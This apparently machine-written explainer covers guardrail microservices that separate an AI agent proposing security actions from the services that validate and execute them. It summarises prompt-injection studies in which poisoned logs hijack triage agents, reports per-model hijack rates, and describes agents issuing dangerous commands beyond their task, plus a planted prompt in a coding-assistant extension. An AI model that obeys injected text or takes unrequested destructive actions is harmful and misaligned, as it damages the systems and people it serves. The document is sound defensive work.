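# Guardrail microservices: separating the agent that proposes an action from the service that approves it

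## What is a guardrail microservice, and which duties does it separate?

A guardrail microservice is a separately run program that checks the actions an AI agent proposes before any of them takes effect. The design suits work such as computer security, where an agent reads material that strangers can write and its actions can do damage. An agent that reads intrusion alerts may propose blocking a network address or disabling an employee's account, and a mistake can cut off customers or lock out staff. The agent can only submit a request, which a validator rewrites into a standard form and approves or rejects. An executor holds the passwords and keys needed to carry out the request.

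Such an agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to its input. The model can't act on its own, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, ordinary programs that search a database, send a message or edit a firewall rule. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), an architecture for agents that manage computing infrastructure, describes this as a loop in which the agent receives a goal, reasons over its context, selects a tool, observes the result and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal. Each result becomes part of the model's input, so anything a tool returns can influence the next call. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which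 means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them.

The industry uses "guardrail" loosely for any check on a model or its actions. Some guardrails are library code inside the agent's own process. A microservice is a small program that does one job, runs separately from the programs that use it and answers their requests over a network. In the strict sense, a guardrail microservice is a validator that runs this way, with its own identity, credentials and policy. Vendors also use "guardrail microservice" for text filters, which do a different job.

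### One alert, from log line to firewall

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions, receive more alerts than their analysts can read, and most are false or trivial. *CORTEX* (2025) divides triage, the sorting of these alerts, among several LLM agents. One manages the sequence, one assigns the alert to a workflow, others gather evidence, and the last reconciles the evidence and writes a report with a verdict and the addresses and accounts involved. The process ends with that report. If an agent also proposes a remedy, the guardrail belongs at that step.

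Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built a system that takes this step (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026). Suppose a server logs repeated failed logins to its administrator account from the address 198.51.100.7. A small program on the server forwards the events over an encrypted connection to a central manager. The manager combines them into an incident record with the machine's identity, a severity score and, where it can derive one, the attacker's tactic. The triage agent receives this record and a redacted excerpt of the log. It reasons in a loop with limits on steps and time, then returns an assessment and a list of proposed actions.

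The agent can only pick from six intents and cannot write its own commands. The intents are to block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script whose template the manager controls. Here the agent picks the first and supplies the address. *RuralShield* (2026), a design for healthcare providers with few resources, gives the agent even less control. The model names a playbook (a prepared set of response steps) and explains its choice, while ordinary software selects the targets.

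Next the validator normalises the proposal by rewriting it as a canonical action, or rejects it if more than one reading is possible. Different agents and tools express the same operation in different ways, and a single form lets one policy cover them all. In *AIRGuard* (2026) the normalised record has four fields: the capability, which is a label from a fixed list; the target; the expected effect; and the resource whose content most directly caused the agent to propose the action. For the failed logins these might be "block network address", 198.51.100.7, "the server stops accepting traffic from this address", and the log excerpt. The last field lets the validator take into account that an outsider's text prompted the action.

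In the design by Koutidis and colleagues, the validator then applies three checks: the intent must be on the list, each argument must match the pattern for its type, and the finished command must use a permitted program and contain no characters with a special meaning to the command interpreter. In a live test across three attack chains, the manager stopped the model's errors, which were imprecise targets and drifting intents, before any command left it. But the checks cover only form, so a correctly written address that belongs to the company's largest customer would pass. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intent and argument remains open to attack. A validator therefore also needs rules about which actions are acceptable, such as a list of addresses that no automated action may block.

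*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and governing company agents, allows three outcomes at this point: authorised, needs approval, or denied. If the action needs approval, the system stops before causing any side effects, saves its state and waits for a person.

After approval, the executor carries out the action. In the system of Koutidis and colleagues, the manager fills in a command template for the right operating system, and the program on the server runs the command against the local firewall. A careful executor first verifies the approval. In *RuralShield*, it checks the recorded human decision before containing anything and takes no action if the approval has expired or the request was refused or timed out.

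A log records each step. Koutidis and colleagues store every command with the model's reasons and the result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* also records the proposal and the decision when an action is refused. These records are useful because, as *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance* (2026) points out, a sudden rise in refusals can indicate a faulty policy, a misbehaving agent or an attack. A log can also lose records without warning. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that a simple ledger file under load lost 9.66% of records with two programs writing at once and 31.32% with eight.

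All of this works only if the credentials follow the roles.

| Component | Part in the example | Credentials it holds | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Reads the incident, proposes the block | Read access to alerts and logs; an identity for submitting proposals | Approve a proposal or change the firewall |
| Validator | Normalises and judges the proposal | The key that signs approvals | Change the firewall |
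| Executor | Checks the approval, applies the block | The firewall and user-directory accounts; the means to verify a signature | Issue an approval |
| Log | Keeps the proposal, decision and result | Control of its own storage, which the others can add to but not edit | Approve or carry out anything |

Published systems divide these duties differently. Koutidis and colleagues run the triage agent's service and the argument checks inside the same manager, so their main division is between the language model and everything else. The gateway in *AAGATE* (2025) validates inputs and also stores the refresh tokens (long-lived secrets that a program exchanges for short-term access) in its own vault. This keeps the tokens away from the agent, but a fault in the gateway could affect both the check and the power to act. In *ZeroGate* (2026), a review service signs each pass with its own key, but the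 client that requests the pass also holds the credential for the interface it will call. *ZeroGate* concedes that this does not prove that the client cannot bypass the gate. *KedgeFlow* (2026) does not count an approval as independent authorisation if the agent itself supplies it, for instance as a field that reads "approved=true" in a tool response.

### Dividing the decision and dividing the powers

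The table combines two different rules. One is separation of duties, which divides a decision between parties. It comes from accounting, where the clerk who requests a payment may not also approve it. Jing applies it to agents and says that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the rule as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An organisation that adopts AC-5 must identify and document the duties that need separating and define access rights to match. In its discussion of the control, NIST adds that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. By the same reasoning, a party other than the validator should keep the log.

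AC-5 concerns individuals and their roles, so applying it to software is an extension. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, offers an example. An agent there can issue permissions to its child agents but never to itself, and in the paper's "write, gate, execute" pattern no party both writes a piece of code and runs it. NIST says AC-5 lowers the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", which means that two dishonest employees would have to conspire. This protection can be weaker with two language models because the same malicious text may mislead both, so a second model adds little if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

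Privilege separation means splitting a system into programs with different rights, so that the part most exposed to hostile input has few of them. It applies the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should have only the rights needed for the job. Those rights then limit the damage an error or a break-in can do. NIST's version, control AC-6, expressly covers processes that act on behalf of users, so it applies to a triage agent. One of its enhancements calls for separate processing domains, such as virtual machines. According to NIST, a minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 changed neither AC-5 nor AC-6.

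Saltzer and Schroeder also define a "protected subsystem", a set of procedures and data that outside programs can reach only through designated entry points. The executor is one, because the triage agent cannot access the firewall account and the executor's entry point accepts only approved actions. Saltzer and Schroeder use "separation of privilege" to describe a lock that needs two keys, which different people or programs can hold. This is closer to separation of duties than the name suggests.

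A system that divides only the decision or only the power to act is still vulnerable to a hijacked agent. For example, a company might require a manager's consent before anyone disables an account, but leave the directory password in the agent's process. A hijacked agent can then use the password to disable accounts without that consent. If the company instead gives the password only to an executor that performs whatever the agent sends, an attacker who controls the agent can get the same result through the executor. A guardrail microservice therefore needs an independent judgement that the agent cannot supply and an executor that will not act without it.

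Security engineers call the checking part of this arrangement a reference monitor. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), which traces the idea to Anderson's 1972 description, treats the LLM as an untrusted component that proposes actions and gives enforcement to a small control plane that contains no LLM. A reference monitor must check every attempt by a program to use a resource against what that program may do (complete mediation), resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test. The governance layer that Jing tested, with 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file of 17 rules, is short enough for one reviewer to read. A validator that relies on a language model meets the size requirement poorly, because nobody can read a model's parameters and establish what it will approve.

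### Text filters under the same name

NVIDIA offers three guardrail microservices in its NeMo Guardrails software. One screens for harmful or biased content and was trained on over 35,000 human-labelled samples. Another keeps a conversation on approved topics. The third detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. All three evaluate text, but a validator has to decide whether a particular agent may take a particular action on a particular target at that moment, and the wording of a request is little help in deciding that. For example, a content filter would have no reason to block a polite, on-topic request to disable the finance director's account. *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance* calls it a "category error" to treat content filtering as agent safety, though it grants that the filters are useful.

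The system of Koutidis and colleagues checks both text and actions. A NeMo Guardrails proxy between the triage agent and the language model screens incoming text for injected instructions and outgoing text for personal data and network details. The proxy caught 189 of 200 adversarial inputs, compared with 50 for the bare model with the same classification prompt, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Protection against the 11 inputs that got through depended on the closed list of intents and the argument checks. The text filter runs as its own network service, while the action checks run inside the manager.

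Some designs fall between the two. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) wraps NeMo Guardrails around a security model and uses the output filter to inspect the proposed action. The filter blocks a response that is not valid JSON (a standard data format), lacks an action field, or names an action other than blocking an address, deleting a file, killing a process or doing nothing. This goes beyond filtering by topic, but an LLM makes the judgement from a written prompt, and the criteria for blocking do not cover a permitted action against the wrong target.

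An action check doesn't have to be a network service either. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) are part of the agent framework, and they intercept each tool call before it runs and pass it, block it or send back a correction. Whether to run such a check in a separate process depends on overhead and exposure. The division of authority depends on which component holds the credentials. If the agent has the firewall password, a filter on another machine that returns "unsafe" is only advisory, because the agent can still make the change. An operator can test this by switching off the service and having the agent try to block an address. If the block succeeds, the agent has the authority to act without the service's approval.

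## Why is the triage agent not trusted, and what does trusting the validator assume?

The triage agent gets no authority to act because an attacker may have written part of what it reads, and because language models make serious mistakes even without interference. The system's safety therefore depends on the validator and the executor. A threat model states such assumptions and lists what needs protecting (the assets), who might attack, where an attacker can reach the system (the entry points), and where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust (the trust boundaries).

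### Assets, attackers and entry points

In security operations, the assets include the services and accounts that a wrong action could shut down, the passwords and personal data that end up in logs, and the ability to detect intrusions. An attacker gains if the agent blocks a paying customer, copies a secret into its reply, or dismisses a real attack as harmless. The design adds three more assets: the policy, the key that signs approvals, and the record of decisions.

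Attacking the agent requires very little access. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, assume a remote attacker who has no credentials, can't reach the internal network and can't alter logs after collection. The attacker sends traffic to a public server, which records the requested web address, the user-agent string that identifies the browser and any username tried at login, all of which the sender chooses. Security logs are meant to record suspicious requests, so an attempted break-in puts the attacker's text in the logs the agent reads.

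*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, sorts attackers by their access. External attackers can change only what the agent might retrieve, such as a web page, a document or the description of a third-party tool. User-level attackers can add text to the agent's direct input. Internal attackers can tamper with the model or its memory, which does the most damage but is the least practical. A triage agent always faces external attackers, because its job is to read records of their activity.

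False data can do harm even if it contains no instructions, so a filter that looks only for hidden instructions could miss it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry, the logs and measurements that systems produce, as a channel an adversary can write to. The paper describes an attack in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry and led infrastructure agents to compromise their own clusters. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.

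### A trust map for security operations

Koutidis and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at least one application log and the content of requests to monitored services, but has not compromised the manager, the language model or the operator's workstation. The attacker can influence the model through the logs, but can't change its parameters or take over the server that runs it. The attacker has three goals, and the map lists a control for each.

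| Attacker's goal | Control | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model follow instructions in a log line | The proxy screens text before the model reads it | 11 of 200 test attacks got through |
| Make the model recommend an action against a harmless machine | The manager checks the arguments | A correctly written request against the wrong machine passes |
| Obtain sensitive log content through the model's reply | The proxy screens the reply | Koutidis and colleagues give no detection rate for replies |

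The map treats log content as attacker-controlled, the model's provider as semi-trusted, and the control plane (the manager and its checks) as fully trusted. "Semi-trusted" means that the model may choose among the permitted actions, but it must not see unredacted personal or infrastructure data, and the system must never execute its output word for word. Trust boundaries separate the monitored machine, the manager, the proxy, the model provider and the executor. Data becomes more restricted as it crosses these boundaries, starting as raw text from the attacker and ending as a command built from an approved template.

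The triage agent's service and the argument checks are both in the fully trusted manager, so a bug in the code that prepares hostile log text for the model could give an attacker a foothold next to those checks. A guardrail microservice instead puts the whole triage agent on the untrusted side of the trust boundary.

### What poisoned logs do to an agent

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often log text can take control of agents that debug cloud systems. Shah wrote 32 log entries with malicious instructions and 10 harmless ones, and placed them among realistic records in real cloud storage. Eight models could read these records and issue any cloud or shell command, though the test software intercepted every command and ran none. Each model went through 160 attack trials, five per malicious entry, under each of three system prompts.

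The table shows results for the "active" prompt, which told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. The hijack rate is the share of attack trials in which the model's first dangerous command copied the attacker's exactly. The influence rate is the share of trials with any dangerous command.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Attack trials in which the model noticed an injection (of 160) | Dangerous commands on harmless entries (of 50 trials) |
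|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 15 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 14 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 16 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 34 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 128 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 115 | 0 |

Noticing an attack did not reliably prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied an injected command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised part of an injected command as malicious, removed that part and issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Six of the eight models, all except the two Claude models, issued commands that would have run the attacker's code on the machine.

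These rates probably overstate the danger to a well-restricted agent, since Shah's agents could issue arbitrary commands and many production agents can't. Shah also identified dangerous commands using unvalidated text patterns. The tests date from April 2026, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, the rates varied widely between models, so an organisation that relies on its model's resistance has to reassess its safety every time it changes models.

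Input filters helped little. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected 1 of the 32 malicious entries, and Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI detected 1 but also flagged a harmless entry. Shah gives no rate for Amazon's Bedrock guardrail because it doesn't inspect tool results. The filters did recognise the same instructions when Shah presented them without the surrounding log text.

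The proxy Koutidis and colleagues tested did far better, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Its prompt explicitly distinguished logs that describe an attack from logs that contain instructions, and its test attacks came from published jailbreak collections, whereas Shah wrote entries to suit cloud operations. The difference suggests that a filter's score on one set of attacks poorly predicts its performance on another.

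Telling the model not to act worked better than filtering. When Shah's prompt asked only for findings and prohibited fixes, the hijack rate fell to zero for four models and below 2% for three more, though it was still 30.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. But an agent that may only report cannot propose remedies, and Jing found that a prompt allowing actions subject to approval is much weaker. Shah recommends a policy engine outside the model that approves reading, requires consent for changes, and blocks shell commands and changes to access rights. *LogJack* does not test that arrangement as a complete defence.

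Poisoned logs can also distort an agent's judgement without producing any command. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, synthetic logs with four types of injected text. They tested each combination of attack, defence and task on 120 malicious logs. Under a basic prompt, the most effective attack led the model to classify 68% of the logs as benign. When the task was to recommend a remedy, at most 39% of responses advised no action or discouraged escalation.

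Summaries were the most vulnerable, and the strongest attack succeeded 96% of the time. The summaries from those successful attacks left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no response was necessary, but none explicitly labelled the log benign. Restricting the output to prepared forms reduced the success rate to 38%. These attacks can also affect human approval, because a person who sees only the agent's summary may be deciding based on the attacker's account.

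### Mistakes with no manipulation

A triage agent can also choose the wrong target or the wrong remedy by itself. In their live test, Koutidis and colleagues sent 54 alerts from three simulated intrusions to their agent, which returned 41 proposed actions. For repeated login attempts, all 36 proposals named the right address to block. The agent also correctly proposed killing a malicious process, but it took the target from an alert's metadata instead of the process number in the log. The argument check rejects such a target.

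The third intrusion involved a stolen account. The agent proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the user. Koutidis and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to focus on the most prominent field in the log, and they count the error as contained because blocking an address is on the permitted list. But the four proposals were correctly formed, so the argument check would not have stopped them. They did not run because the operators had set the system to require manual approval. If the blocks had run, the stolen account would have remained active.

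Agents can also exceed their task by treating a record of past actions as an instruction. Some of the harmless entries in *LogJack* were reports of resolved incidents that listed the steps engineers had already taken. Shah included them to test whether models would repeat those steps. Across all the harmless entries, Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%.

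Attackers can sometimes exploit these ordinary errors. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who publish malicious software packages under names that language models often invent. An agent that invents such a name may then install the malicious package, even though nobody has injected anything into its input.

The most common failure in triage may be failing to act on real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and asked GPT-4.1 to investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. It compared five ways of organising the investigation. The best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%, although nobody tried to manipulate the model.

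The triage agent is not trusted because it can treat an empty search result as a sign of safety, even though the search may have looked in the wrong place. In one approach, where each search result guided the next search, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. The exact rates may not carry over to other networks, because nearly all the attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors.

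The validator can't catch an attack that the triage agent wrongly dismisses, because a dismissed alert produces no proposal to check. Tsegai and colleagues reduced missed attacks to 3.1% with a different triage process, in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict, another judges it, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. But human analysts then received 18.4% of all alerts, up from between 8.5% and 14.0%. An organisation that wants protection against missed attacks has to improve the triage or have people review samples of dismissed alerts.

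### What "fully trusted" means

Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the system's security policy, whether or not there is good reason to have confidence in it. They call it trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, and NIST defines trustworthiness as being worthy of trust to meet whatever critical requirements apply. When Koutidis and colleagues call their control plane fully trusted, they are describing how much depends on it, and the label is not evidence that the control plane works.

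Jing distrusts the agent more than Koutidis and colleagues do, assuming that it is the adversary or that an attacker has taken it over, and that it can send any output in pursuit of a goal. This assumption removes the need to estimate how often an injection succeeds. But security then depends entirely on the gate, the policy file and the log, which Jing assumes the agent cannot modify.

For a guardrail microservice, trusting the validator involves at least six separate assumptions.

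| Part | Assumption | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Code | It rewrites proposals and applies the rules correctly | A harmful proposal receives a valid approval, or a legitimate one fails |
| Policy | It expresses what the organisation wants, and only authorised people can change it | The validator approves harmful actions consistently |
| Keys | Nobody else can sign an approval | An attacker can forge approvals without contacting the validator |
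| Host | An attacker can't alter the service, read its memory or stop it | The attacker gains control of approvals, or an outage leaves proposals unchecked |
| Input data | Facts about machines, users and incidents are accurate and current | A correct rule gives the wrong answer |
| Model, if there is one | It judges reliably and resists instructions in what it reads | Text that misleads the model can obtain an approval |

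Short code is easier to check, but it can still be wrong. Jing's short governance layer had four defects, and Jing found all of them by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. One defect made the system stricter than intended and another looked like an ordinary passing case, so neither showed up in the overall scores.

To protect the policy, Jing computes digital fingerprints of the policy file and the gate's code and stores them where the agent cannot write. This makes any later change to the files detectable, but it doesn't show whether the rules were right in the first place.

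*RuralShield* sends a human approver signed links, and its request handler checks the signature, the expiry time, the state of the request and the version of the secret before it resumes the workflow. The signature uses a shared secret, which needs protection in every program that holds it, because any program that can verify a link could also create one. An executor that verified approvals this way could also issue them. A public-key signature avoids this problem because the key that verifies it can't produce new signatures.

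The host assumption is easy to overlook when the validator and the agent share a machine. Jing relies on a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system, to keep the agent away from the gate and its files. In tests of the real sandbox, 1 of 66 actions deleted a decoy file outside the permitted area without being denied. Jing doesn't report that this gap exposed the gate, but the assumption that the agent can't tamper with the gate depends on the same sandbox. Running the validator on another machine replaces this dependence with one on the network.

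*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) describes a design that sends actions of high or critical risk to a human operator when no validator is available. Only an operator can assign the validator role, so an agent can't declare itself a validator. Validators' own outputs are exempt from validation, because otherwise each check would require another. As in any chain of checks, mistakes by the last component go uncaught.

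Trusting the validator also means trusting its input data, which usually gets too little scrutiny. Suppose the policy prohibits automated blocking of any payment server, and the validator looks up each address in an inventory. If the inventory is a month old, it may not list a payment server that the company installed last week, and the validator will approve the block even though it is working correctly. An attacker who can write to the inventory, or to the incident record that the validator consults, can cause the same error deliberately. The validator therefore needs sources that the triage agent cannot edit.

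A validator that uses a language model brings the model's weaknesses into the trusted part of the system. In tests by Koutidis and colleagues, 10 of the 11 attacks that passed the input filter were requests that the filtering model judged ambiguous. If a model makes the final decision on actions, a similarly uncertain judgement can lead to approval, and an attacker who compromises the model may be able to choose which proposals pass.

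### Threats the design leaves open

A validator enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. If the rules let an agent disable any account without a person's approval, a hijacked agent can lock out the whole security team, and the validator will approve every request. Separating the roles doesn't prevent this because the mistake is in the rules. People have to find such mistakes by reviewing the policy and testing it with actions it should reject.

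Another gap is compromised suppliers, which Jing explicitly excludes, along with cooperation between several agents. Shah cites an incident in which attackers inserted a prompt into an extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, telling it to delete cloud storage, shut down servers and remove user accounts. An independent validator could refuse such requests, since the tampering affected only the agent's side. It would offer no protection if the attackers had tampered with a software library that the agent and validator shared.

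Permitted actions can also do harm, such as blocking an address that hundreds of customers share. An attacker may also trigger a rapid series of permitted actions that are each harmless alone. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions per cycle and make each rule wait before acting on the same target again. These limits slow the damage and give operators time to notice it, but they don't show which permitted blocks were mistakes.

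## How is a proposed action put into a form that can be checked?

A validator can apply its rules only if it can work out exactly what a proposal would do. The canonical action is therefore a record with a fixed set of typed fields, and the validator rejects any proposal that doesn't fit them. The executor runs only that record.

### Why commands are hard to judge

Suppose the triage agent could submit a shell command, a line of text that the operating system interprets and runs. The validator would have to predict the command's effect from its text, which is difficult because many texts have the same effect. An administrator can block an address on a Linux server with any of several firewall programs, each with its own syntax, or by adding a network route that discards the traffic. One line can also contain several commands. A rule that searches for forbidden words will miss harmful commands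 that are worded differently and reject harmless ones that contain a forbidden word.

A typed record leaves much less to interpret. A record for blocking an address might have three fields: an operation from a short list, a valid network address, and a duration in seconds. The validator can look up the address in a list of protected machines and compare the duration with a maximum. An attacker can't add a second command because the record has no field for one.

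Agents often produce structured tool calls, but equivalent requests can still look different. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for authorising agents' actions just before they run, gives three versions of one request: the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production", a call to a tool named "deploy" with the environment "prod", and an action named "release" with the environment "production". A policy that prohibits only the second version would let the third through. Faramesh converts all three into the same record, with the operation "deploy", the resource "payments" and the environment "production".

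A stable record also lets investigators test a past action against the current policy without rerunning the agent, which might propose a different action.

### The steps of normalisation

Suppose the triage agent proposes to "lock" the user "m.silva". The validator can normalise the proposal in five steps:

1. Parse the text into named fields. The validator rejects a proposal that is malformed or gives the same field twice, since two programs might read different values from it.
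2. Map the operation to a closed list. A table that the developers wrote might translate "lock", "suspend" and "deactivate" into "disable user". If a word isn't in the table, the validator rejects the proposal and doesn't guess the nearest match.
3. Check the type of each argument. A user name must have the format of a user name, and a process number must be a positive whole number.
4. Resolve each name to a real object. The validator looks up "m.silva" in the staff directory and replaces the name with the account's permanent identifier. If two accounts match, it rejects the proposal.
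5. Fill in the defaults. The proposal doesn't mention open sessions, so the record states whether disabling the account also ends them.

The validator sets the default in the last step because a software update to the executor could otherwise change the effect of an action that the validator had already approved.

Developers need to be careful in the third step with fields that the validator doesn't recognise. Fatmi treats irrelevant extra fields as noise for normalisation to remove, which is safe only if the developers know that the field is irrelevant. Suppose the agent adds "dry_run: true" to request a rehearsal, and the validator drops the field because it isn't on its list. The executor would then disable the account for real. Rejecting any proposal with an unknown field avoids this, but also blocks some harmless proposals.

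Free text is even harder to convert. A rule-based parser recognises only the phrases its developers anticipated, and a language model may turn the same sentence into different records from one run to the next. It is simpler to have the triage agent fill in the form and to reject anything else.

### What the function must guarantee

Normalisation can be written as a function N. For every proposal p, including text that makes no sense, N(p) must be either a canonical action or a rejection.

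N should be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a framework for tracking what a user has authorised, the tool call c is a random draw from the model's possible outputs, but N maps each c to a single canonical action. This action is a = N(c) = (op, arg), where op identifies the operation and arg contains its complete arguments. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) similarly requires that identical inputs give an identical decision at the next step, with no model inference in the evaluation. Adjusting a model's settings doesn't achieve this. Koutidis and colleagues use a low temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but this only reduces the variation between runs.

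Looking up names complicates determinism because directories change. The name "m.silva" may refer to a different person next year. The staff directory is therefore also an input to N, and an investigator who wants to reproduce a result needs the version that N used.

N should also be idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, so N(N(p)) = N(p) for every proposal p it accepts. This matters when a program retries a request or a second component normalises it again. For example, characters in a web address can be encoded more than once. If N removes one layer of encoding each time, the validator might approve one address and a later component might act on another.

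Neither property helps if the executor runs the original text, because any difference in how the validator and the executor read that text would become a way around the policy. Fatmi's system computes a fingerprint of the canonical action, a short code that changes if any part of the action changes, and attaches decisions and log entries to that fingerprint.

Fatmi also requires that proposals with the same effect always produce the same canonical action. This is the hardest property to achieve, because no general method can determine whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing. A closed list of operations makes the task manageable, since developers need to handle only those operations. Two operations on the list can still have nearly the same effect. For example, blocking every address an employee uses is almost the same as disabling the employee's account, so a policy that protects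 the account must cover both actions.

The opposite mistake is to treat different requests as the same. In an example by Fatmi, three versions of an email request produce the same record, even though one has an extra space at the end of the message. Removing that space is harmless in an email but could change a password or a file name. Each type of field therefore needs its own rules about which differences to ignore.

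In Fatmi's test, 10,000 normalisations produced a single fingerprint, and the median normalisation took 0.42 milliseconds on an ordinary workstation. The step can therefore be fast and repeatable. But the test used a fixed format and variants that Fatmi had chosen, so it provides little evidence of how normalisation would handle equivalent requests that nobody anticipated.

### The Clark–Wilson rule for untrusted input

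The idea is much older than language models. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson described a model for keeping commercial records, such as bank accounts, correct. They called the protected records constrained data items, and data from outside, such as what a customer types into a form, unconstrained data items. Only approved programs, called transformation procedures, may change the protected records.

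Their rule C5 covers untrusted input. UC Davis' *Lecture 8* (2026) states that a procedure that takes such input must perform only valid transformations, or none, "for any possible value" of the input. It either converts the input into a constrained data item or rejects it. In a guardrail microservice, the proposal is the unconstrained item, the canonical action is the constrained one, and N is the transformation procedure. A validator that checks for known bad inputs and accepts the rest does not satisfy C5, because the rule applies to every possible value.

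C5 is a certification rule, so people must establish that the procedure satisfies it, whereas the system applies enforcement rules while it runs. Someone therefore has to examine N and test it with strange inputs, and a short list of operations with simple arguments makes this feasible. Rule C4 also requires every procedure to write enough to an append-only log to reconstruct the operation. For N, this means keeping both the original proposal and the canonical action.

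### What belongs in the record

*AIRGuard*, *Faramesh* and *ARBITER* all use a closed list of operations but differ in what else they record. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies the idea to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines.

| Part of the record | *AIRGuard* | Fatmi | Habibi and Leon-Garcia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | A capability from a fixed list | A verb from a controlled vocabulary | One of four actions |
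| Object | The target | The target system and the resource within it | One target |
| Size of the effect | A short structured description | A category for the scope of impact | A numerical budget |
| Origin | The resource that most influenced the proposal | The identity on whose behalf the agent acts | None in the action itself; the system stores the evidence beside it |
| Later checks | None in the record | None in the record | How long to watch the result, and when to undo it |

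Fatmi excludes prompts and the agent's reasoning from the record because they are neither stable nor authoritative. If an agent proposes the same block twice for the same person, once because an analyst asked and once because of text in an attacker's log, the two proposals can therefore produce the same record. *AIRGuard* records the log as the influence in the second case, so the validator can be stricter. But identifying which resource "most directly caused" a proposal requires a judgement about the model's behaviour, which is harder to make deterministic than checking an address.

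*AIRGuard* tests a complete guard built on such records, using the AgentTrap benchmark of 91 attacks and 50 harmless tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the guard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 36.3% to 5.5%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 88% to 84%. On a second benchmark, with GPT-5.4-mini, putting the same policy in the agent's prompt reduced successful attacks only from 22% to 17%. Enforcing it outside the model reduced them to 4%, but the agent then completed 75% of harmless tasks, down from 86%.

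These figures cover the whole guard, including its trust labels and risk estimates, so they don't isolate the benefit of normalisation. A clear record of an action also doesn't guarantee that the guard will judge it correctly. Of the 17 attacks that still succeeded on AgentTrap with two GPT models, 11 did so because the guard didn't recognise the decisive action as dangerous.

*AIRGuard* also needs an adapter for each agent framework to translate its tool calls. An adapter can't help if a tool hides its side effects or runs generated code outside the guard. Similarly, the record "run script, target: cleanup.sh" is correctly typed, but its effect depends on what the script contains. Koutidis and colleagues therefore let their agent request only scripts whose templates the manager controls.

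### Budget caps in ARBITER

Habibi and Leon-Garcia's system responds when a web service becomes slower than its target, for example when too many requests take longer than 300 milliseconds. A planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, reads a summary of the evidence and proposes one action. The action can be to add one copy of a service, raise a service's processor allowance by up to 0.1 of a processor, remove one copy from an overloaded machine, or return to an earlier version without adding capacity.

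The typed record that contains the action also includes its preconditions, its expected effect, the planner's confidence and the condition for undoing the change. The controller saves the current state before adding copies of the service or changing its processor allowance, and restores that state if the copies stop being ready to handle requests.

When the proposed action is a rollback, "the previous version" can be ambiguous after several changes, so the controller looks up the exact name of the earlier software image in its record of recent changes.

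Habibi and Leon-Garcia first tested the system with fixed rules as the planner, on a cluster of four machines running a social network application. They installed a faulty version of one service in ten runs, and the planner chose to return to the earlier version every time. The fault used extra processor time in five runs and only delayed responses in the other five. In separate runs with the same two faults, Kubernetes' standard autoscaler added copies of the faulty version when the fault used processor time, and did nothing when the fault only delayed responses.

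They then gave the ten recorded situations to three Claude models. All 30 answers matched the fixed rules' choices, including the name of the version to restore. In a separate live test, the visible delay appeared in one service but came from another. Claude Sonnet's proposals, after passing the same checks, led to action on the correct service in all five runs. The common record lets an operator replace the planner without changing the validator or the executor.

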